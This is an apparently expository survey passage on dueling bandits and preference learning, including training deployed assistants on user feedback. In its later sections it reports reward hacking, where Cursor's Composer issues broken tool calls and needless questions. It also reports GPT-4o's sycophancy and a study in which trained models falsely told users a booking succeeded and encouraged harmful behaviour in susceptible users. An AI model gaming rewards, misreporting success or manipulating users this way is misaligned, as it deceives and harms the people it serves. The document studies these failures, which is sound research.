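Suppose half of all raters like short answers and half like long ones, and each rater picks the length they prefer 90% of the time. If each comparison goes to a random rater, the learner will receive a 50:50 split, just as if nobody cared about length.

Uncertainty sampling keeps selecting this pair because the answer carries one full bit of uncertainty, however many times the pair has been queried. The method treats disagreement between people as uncertainty that more answers could reduce.

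A learner with several reward models can avoid this by checking whether they disagree. If each model fits a different resample of n answers, the predictions for a pair with a true split of p will vary by about √(p(1−p)/n). After 100 answers, that is 5 percentage points for the divided pair and 3 for a pair that splits 90:10. Both figures shrink with more answers, so the learner eventually moves on. But if it ranks pairs by variance, as Christiano and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues did, it needs 2.8 times as many answers on the divided pair as on the 90:10 pair to reach the same variance. Ranking by expected information gain corrects for this, since the gain is about 0.007 bits for either pair after 100 answers.

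However, the models will not distinguish the two groups. They will all predict 50%, which is correct for a rater chosen at random but wrong for each individual rater.

The outcome is worse if none of the learner's models allows for an even split. Suppose the learner considers only two possibilities, that people prefer short answers 90% of the time or that they prefer long ones 90% of the time. Each rating then multiplies the odds by nine in favor of the possibility it supports. If raters are in fact evenly split, one side will be ahead by about eight on average after 100 ratings, purely by chance. A lead of eight gives odds of 43 million to one, so the learner will adopt that side's preference and stop asking.

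To detect the groups, the learner has to record who made each judgment. It could ask 20 people to judge two pairs, each containing a short and a long answer. About 10 people would pick the same length both times if they all chose at random, compared with about 16 if they belonged to the two groups. Random choice would produce 16 or more matches only 0.6% of the time. The learner could then fit a separate reward for each group, but more labels would not settle whose preference it should follow when it can give only one answer.

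### Preferences that change

A 50:50 split can also arise because everyone changed their mind halfway through. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, analysed the worst case, in which the preference matrix can be different in every round. Requiring one arm to beat all others throughout would defeat the purpose, so they compare the learner with the arm that has the highest total Borda score, its average win rate against the other arms added up over all rounds. Their algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, works as follows:

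1. Give each of the K arms the same probability.
2. Draw two arms, x and y, independently from these probabilities, and ask which is better.
3. If x wins, add 1/(K q(x) q(y)) to x's running score, where q(x) and q(y) are the current probabilities of the two arms.
4. Make each arm's new probability proportional to e^(c × score), where c is a small constant. Mix in a small chance of picking any arm at random, and return to step 2.

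The division in step 3 gives more weight to wins in rare pairings. An arm therefore gains, on average, its current win rate against a uniformly random opponent, even though the learner seldom draws some opponents.

The expected regret is at most 6(K ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3), and Saha and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the order K^(1/3)T^(2/3) by more than logarithmic factors. With ten arms, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 after about 5 million answers. Halving that bound takes eight times as many answers, whereas it would take four times as many if regret grew with the square root of T.

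Regret grows this fast because the learner may have to keep showing arms it knows are poor. The Borda winner can depend entirely on how well the good arms do against the bad ones. In the earlier example of three texts, B has a higher Borda score than A only because it does so much better against the flawed text C.

The rate improves under a different benchmark, even though preferences still change arbitrarily. In *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gaillard (2022) measure regret by how strongly users would have preferred one fixed arm to the two the learner chose, and obtain a rate of order √(KT). As in Sparring, they run two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm against each other, but they use an algorithm designed for changing rewards. If preferences are fixed and there is a Condorcet winner, the same method has logarithmic regret.

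Regret against a fixed arm is a poor measure of a learner's choices if preferences reverse. *ANACONDA* (2022) gives an example in which one arm is best in the first half of the rounds and another is best in the second. A learner that plays a single arm throughout can have low regret against any fixed arm while choosing poorly half the time. Dynamic regret instead compares each choice with the best arm in that round.

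*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) proves that, with K arms and T answers, the best possible dynamic regret is of order √(SKT) when preferences switch S times, apart from logarithmic factors. If they switch once every m answers, S is T/m, and average regret stays at order √(K/m) however long the learner runs. With ten arms and a switch every 1,000 answers, that is about 0.1. Collecting answers faster reduces average regret because more of them arrive between switches. If preferences drift gradually, dynamic regret is of order V^(1/3)K^(1/3)T^(2/3), where V measures the total change.

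Saha, Koren and Mansour assume that the learner's choices do not affect how preferences change. That assumption fails for the dog trainers who raised their standards as the dog improved, and for users whose opinions the model influences.

### False answers

Some raters may give wrong answers deliberately. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) considers an adversary who sees the chosen pair and the true answer, and can reverse up to C answers. The reward is again linear in d features.

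A false answer does the most damage where the learner has little data. In the earlier chatbot example, the version with a joke had won 3 of 4 comparisons, for an estimated reward of 1.10. Reversing one of those wins lowers the estimate to 0, whereas reversing one of the 248 wins for the version with an example changes its estimate by only about 0.01. Active query selection favors pairs with little data, so it increases the influence of each false answer.

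The algorithm, Robust Contextual Dueling Bandit, therefore gives such answers less weight when it fits the reward. If w(z) measures how poorly past comparisons cover the difference z between two responses, the weight of the answer is

min(1, α / w(z)),

where the constant α is smaller when the learner expects more false answers. The learner still explores. It picks the pair with the highest sum of the two estimated rewards plus a bonus proportional to w(z).

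Apart from logarithmic factors, regret is at most of order

d√T/κ + dC/κ,

where κ is the smallest slope of the curve linking rewards to choices. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better on every such problem. The second term is no larger than the first as long as C is at most √T, which is 1,000 false answers in a million, or one in a thousand. If a fixed share of answers is false, the bound grows in proportion to T. With ten features and 1% false answers, the second term alone allows an average regret of at least 0.4 per round under the Bradley–Terry model, ignoring constants.

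A more elaborate version for the Bradley–Terry model removes 1/κ from the √T term but not from the term for false answers. The adversary can wait for a lopsided comparison, where the curve is nearly flat, and reverse the answer.

The learner also has to guess C, the number of false answers. Overestimating C loosens the regret bound, while underestimating it means the bound no longer guarantees that the learner learns anything. Some trade-off is unavoidable, because no algorithm can be nearly optimal with honest raters and also guarantee learning when C far exceeds √T. Di and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data.

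### Choosing whom to ask

When raters differ in skill, a learner can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) studies the choice of rater when queries are random, and notes that its method can be combined with active query selection. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) also let the learner decide when to ask. In their hidden utility bandit, the learner either plays an arm, which produces an item whose value it cannot see, or pays a rater to compare two items.

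Each teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model with the reward gap multiplied by a rationality parameter β. At β = 0 the answers are random, and as β grows they become almost certain. The most accurate teacher is not always the most informative. If the gap is g, one answer gives information about its size equal to

β² σ(βg)(1 − σ(βg)),

where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. For a gap of 3, a teacher with β = 50 is practically never wrong and so reveals which item is better but not by how much. With β = 0.8, about 20 answers measure the gap to within one unit (one standard error). With β = 0.01, it takes 40,000. To use these answers, the learner must know β, which Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate.

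Their algorithm keeps a probability for each possible set of item values and arm outcomes, and simulates several steps ahead to decide whether to play an arm or ask a particular teacher. In a simulation, a system recommended academic conferences to a student and could consult three professors, with β of 0, 0.01 and 50. Over 20 problems, choosing which professor to ask produced higher rewards and more accurate estimates than asking one at random. The algorithm also beat methods that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. However, those methods always asked the professor with β = 0.01, who prefers the most relevant kind of paper to the least relevant only 51.7% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence about choosing between moderately good raters.

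Freedman and colleagues assume that all teachers share the same values and differ only in skill and cost. If this is wrong, the learner can mistake a minority for poor raters. If someone consistently prefers what the majority dislikes, β = 0 fits their answers better than any positive value, so the learner would treat those answers as random and stop asking for them.

### Raters with something to gain

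Raters who care about the final policy may exaggerate their preferences to influence it. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this problem when the aim is to maximise the average reward of k raters, each with a different linear reward, using a fixed set of their comparisons. They prove that, under one existing method, a single strategic rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

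A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. With k raters, every strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, even with unlimited labels. For 100 raters, that is at most 1%. The proof uses a theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options.

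Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that policies can adjust the average of each feature independently. They fit a separate reward model to each rater, take the median of each weight, and choose a policy pessimistically. Suppose three raters give length weights of 1, 2 and 3. If the third rater answers as if the weight were 30, the mean rises from 2 to 11, but the median stays at 2. Raters still have a small incentive to misreport because the estimates are uncertain. This incentive shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per rater.

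This protection requires many labels. The bound on the policy's shortfall includes a term proportional to k√(d/n), so keeping that term constant when the number of raters doubles takes four times as many labels from each rater, or eight times as many in total. Each rater's labels must also cover every feature, whereas ordinary reward models pool labels from all raters.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, find that taking the median does not ensure honesty when raters want influence for its own sake. Their online method instead reduces each rater's weight in proportion to the squared error of the probabilities that rater reports. A rater who believes there is a 70% chance that people will prefer a response expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%, so honesty preserves more influence. Regret compared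 with the most accurate rater grows as √T, whereas with simple averaging it can grow in proportion to T. The method works only if the system later observes which response was truly preferred, which Hao and Duan propose to learn from customers who use the model.

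## Learning from the users of deployed assistants, 2024–2026

Several companies now train their assistants directly on how users react. This setting is the closest to the original bandit problem, because the company never learns how a user would have reacted to a different response. The feedback is free, but exploration now means trying out responses on people who came for help.

Few users of deployed assistants react to the responses they get. Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a response to add a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of responses receive one. Telling a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.11% takes about 800,000 responses from each version of a model, by the normal approximation.

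Users who react are also self-selected, as were the eBay customers who gave stars to translations. Suppose a thorough answer satisfies 90% of users and a warm goodbye satisfies 60%, but satisfied users give a heart to 1 in 1,000 answers and 2 in 1,000 goodbyes. The answer then earns hearts 0.09% of the time and the goodbye 0.12%. A learner that maximises hearts will therefore choose the goodbye, and more data will reinforce that choice.

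### Meta's "Love" reactions

Han and colleagues chose hearts after comparing several signals with retention, defined as whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after starting. Hearts had a stronger positive correlation with retention than thumbs-up did, even after controlling for how much people used the chatbot on the first day. People who already like the chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to return, so the correlation does not establish that responses with hearts make people stay.

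The training had three steps:

1. Take a million responses from real conversations, including 100,000 with a heart, and fit a model that predicts the probability of a heart. The researchers call this model P[Love].
2. Add two reward models based on annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety.
3. Train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against all three, with a separate set of prompts for each and a KL penalty. For each prompt, sample four responses and learn from the one with the highest score.

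Step 1 counts every response without a heart as a negative example. TAMER ignored missing signals because the trainer might have stopped watching, and the same caution seems to apply to a chatbot whose users ignore the heart 99.9% of the time. Even so, across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, the average P[Love] score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests.

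The researchers then assigned users at random to three models. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 for all three, and only the weight on P[Love] differed. Each model answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on P[Love] | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
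| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. It may still be too narrow, because the calculation treats all prompts as independent, even though one user can send many.

Both models trained for hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The model with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even to a user who had typed only gibberish. A goodbye can also end the conversation, and the reward for a single response does not count what the user loses when that happens.

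Safety scores fell by a similar amount in both models. P[Love] gave low scores to some justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues concluded that P[Love] was probably useful only for improving tone or style, so the 28% gain is weak evidence that the chatbot became more useful.

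### Cursor's five-hour updates

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding assistant, the Composer model, on signals from users' interactions with it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the system. This is the company's account of its own product, and it gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

Cursor trains its Composer model in cycles of about five hours. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for regressions and releases it if the results are good. Composer receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so almost all the data are on-policy. Bai and colleagues, who used paid raters, updated their models about once a week.

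In live tests of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The faster responses may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid low rewards without doing better work:

- Broken tool calls. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, and the model began to issue broken ones on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor now counts these as negative examples.
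- Needless questions. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so code that it did not write could not lower its score. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits dropped until Cursor changed the reward.

In both cases, the model had an option that was never recorded as a failure. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if not. On a task where the model succeeds 30% of the time, attempting an edit earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call or a question earns 0, so an ordinary bandit algorithm would also stop attempting edits.

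Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has more difficulty cheating with real users than in a simulation, because users want to get something done and developers can learn what to fix from each attempt. This is plausible when users notice the failure. A programmer will soon notice that an assistant has stopped writing code, but a user who enjoys flattery may not see it as a problem.

*InitGen* (2026) describes a model that suggests opening queries to users of an assistant. Like Cursor, its developers update the model often. They do so every day with new interactions, and they compare each new variant with the previous one in a live test.

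### What users write next

A heart gives the learner information about the response it showed, but not about what a better response would be. Users sometimes supply a better response themselves. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, trained a code-completion model at Tencent Cloud on what programmers finally wrote. When the model suggests code, their system records the text immediately before and after the gap to be filled. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes either passage, the system takes the text between them as the correct answer, and a second language model trims it to the length of one suggestion.

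The share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. In bandit terms, a user who finishes the code reveals a good arm that the learner did not show, which is much more informative than a rejection. This takes no extra effort, because programmers have to finish the code anyway. But their code may contain mistakes, which the model will then learn.

Chatbot users seldom rewrite a response, but they often comment on it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied conversations from WildChat, a free chatbot service, and LMSYS, a site where people compare models. In the later turns of long conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback on the previous response, and praise was rare.

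Praise was also a poor guide to quality. Some LMSYS users tried to get a model to break its rules and praised it when it did. Training Vicuna-7B, a small model, on LMSYS conversations to favour praised responses over criticised ones did not change its score on MT-Bench, a test with 80 short two-turn questions. Its score on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, fell from 26.0 to 21.3.

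Liu and colleagues then used the content of the complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini, which is stronger than most of the models in the conversations, write new responses from either the original prompt alone or the prompt and the user's complaint. They trained two small models on these responses. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat data.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
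|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New responses to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New responses to prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint improved results on short questions and worsened them on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and a model trained to guess unstated wishes follows such instructions less closely. The data were also noisy. GPT-4o-mini identified the complaints, and in a test on fully labelled conversations it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback.

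Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback looks unhelpful partly because language models judge the results. They had two models revise flawed responses from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with feedback and 70% without it. The smaller model's rates were 53% and 26%. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, a strong language model asked to choose between the two revisions chose the corrected one in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

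These figures are uncertain because another language model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its agreement with human annotators was only 0.24, where 0 is chance. In a second experiment, where the researchers inserted the errors themselves, agreement was 0.81. The judge chose the corrected revision 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller, so the problem seems real but less severe than the first figures suggest.

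Don-Yehiya and colleagues also excluded about half of the complaints because they expressed only one person's wishes. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe may still suit most people. Follow-up messages are probably most useful for general training when they point out a mistake that any user would want corrected.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid sorting messages into praise and complaints. They run the model a second time on its own response, with the user's next message added to the prompt, and calculate for each token

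ln(probability with the next message / probability without it).

Training makes tokens with positive values more likely and tokens with negative values less likely. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. If adding the complaint to the prompt lowers the probability of one of the extra words from 0.6 to 0.15, that word's value is −1.39. When the user's next message is about something else, the values are close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

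Training an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for containing feedback raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 49.3 to 51.9. Its score on a set of hard prompts, mostly mathematics and coding, rose from 14.0 to 15.5. Training on 14,000 random conversations instead raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only to 50.7 and lowered the hard-prompt score to 13.4. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method does not distinguish honest corrections from attempts to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

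### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had often found these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the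 model used memory and recent data, so the episode does not show how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's usual checks before release did not prevent the problem. The new model generally did well in tests on fixed datasets, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small live test seemed to like it.

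A live test that measures approval cannot show that a model has learned to gain approval at the expense of other goals. Meta's live test could have misled its researchers because hearts were both the training target and the measure of success. They learned what had got worse from the helpfulness score and reading the responses.

OpenAI had given another reason in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, and later said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even if live tests looked good.

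### Models that target susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied an extreme form of this problem with users simulated by other language models. They started with a small Llama 3 model that almost always behaved well and repeatedly retrained it on the simulated users' ratings of its responses. In one task, a user wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. The simulated users gave bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

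In another task, users described a temptation such as drug use or theft. The researchers had only 2% of these users reward the model for encouraging them, and gave this susceptible group backgrounds suggesting gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Ratings from the other 98% of users could not offset theirs, because a contextual bandit learner looks for the best arm in each context, and what users reveal about themselves is part of the context. Those ratings are no evidence against a response that only susceptible users see. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit this way, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its response.

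The remedies only partly worked. Harmful behaviour fell little even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false claims of success in the booking task, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change from the original model. The experiments show that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but they used simulated users, so they don't measure how often real people would reward it.

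### When the learner changes its raters

In the booking task, the bandit algorithm works as intended but receives a misleading reward. Another problem arises when a response changes how the user rates later ones, because the standard bandit model assumes that playing an arm does not affect any arm's future rewards.

Williams and colleagues' third task violates this assumption. A user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and may then do it. In the simulation, users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks because its first response affected the rating it could earn for the next one. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, but the mechanism does not depend on its details.

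Suppose a user approves of candid answers 60% of the time and flattering ones 50% of the time. Each flattering answer raises the approval rate for flattery by one percentage point and lowers the rate for candour by one. The rates are equal after five flattering answers, and after ten, flattery leads by 60% to 50%. A learner that gives ten flattering answers just to estimate their approval rate therefore changes which arm is best. If it then flatters the user every time, it has no further regret, because regret is measured against the user's current approval rates, even if the learner changed them.

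The algorithms for changing preferences described earlier do not solve this problem, because they assume that preferences change independently of the learner's choices. Planning ahead could make it worse. In the example, a learner that considers only the next rating would never choose flattery, but one that plans for many ratings would flatter, accepting lower approval at first to earn more later. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction may reduce flattery that users soon tire of, but it could also reward a model for changing what satisfies them. Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm when they trained over as many as ten turns instead of one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is not very reassuring.

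### Choosing questions for one user

An assistant can also ask people what they want before it answers, which avoids trying out poor responses on them. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, study an assistant that knows nothing about a new user and can ask five questions. Their belief model covers 15 possible preferences for each task, such as the level of detail or the use of analogies. A typical user cares about only two to four, so random questions mostly miss them. Their method, CAPE, works as follows:

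1. Learn from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together.
2. Ask the new user the question whose answer is expected to reveal most about what kind of user this is.
3. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, and repeat until the questions run out.
4. Predict all the preferences, including those not asked about, and give them to a language model that writes the answer.

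For example, suppose half of all users are clinicians and half are patients. If 90% of clinicians and 20% of patients want technical detail, a user who asks for detail is a clinician with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If 80% of clinicians and 10% of patients want references, the chance that this user wants them rises from 45% to 67% without the assistant asking a second question.

When CAPE chose the questions, the answers to medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems scored 80.8% for matching users' preferences, compared with 68.5% with a questioner trained by reinforcement learning. CAPE's preference model has about 12,000 parameters, while the other questioner had eight billion. Most of the gain came from modeling which preferences go together, and adapting the questions to the user's earlier answers saved about one question per conversation. CAPE does not train on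 users' approval of its answers, so its training does not reward manipulating users.

Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Persona*, learn from comparisons instead. Their ID-TAP is a contextual dueling bandit algorithm with 400 arms, each a persona that describes how the assistant should behave, based on the user's history. In each round, one response comes from the persona with the highest estimated reward. The other comes from the persona with the lowest value of

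(estimated shortfall in reward)² / expected information.

A persona with a shortfall of 0.1 and expected information of 0.01 scores 1. One with a shortfall of 0.2 and expected information of 0.08 scores 0.5. The learner shows the second persona's response because its score is lower, even though that response is likely to be worse.

After ten comparisons per request, ID-TAP's final responses beat the same language model's ordinary responses 83.6% of the time, compared with 79.3% for double Thompson sampling. ID-TAP also reuses comparisons from similar earlier requests. On the writing tasks, it overtook the best competing method after about four rounds.

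Both studies used simulated users. A real person making ten comparisons would have to read up to 20 responses before getting a final answer, and few would do that for an ordinary request. CAPE's five short questions are much less work, but they are useful only if people know what they want before seeing an answer. The simulated users knew this because each answered from a fixed profile.
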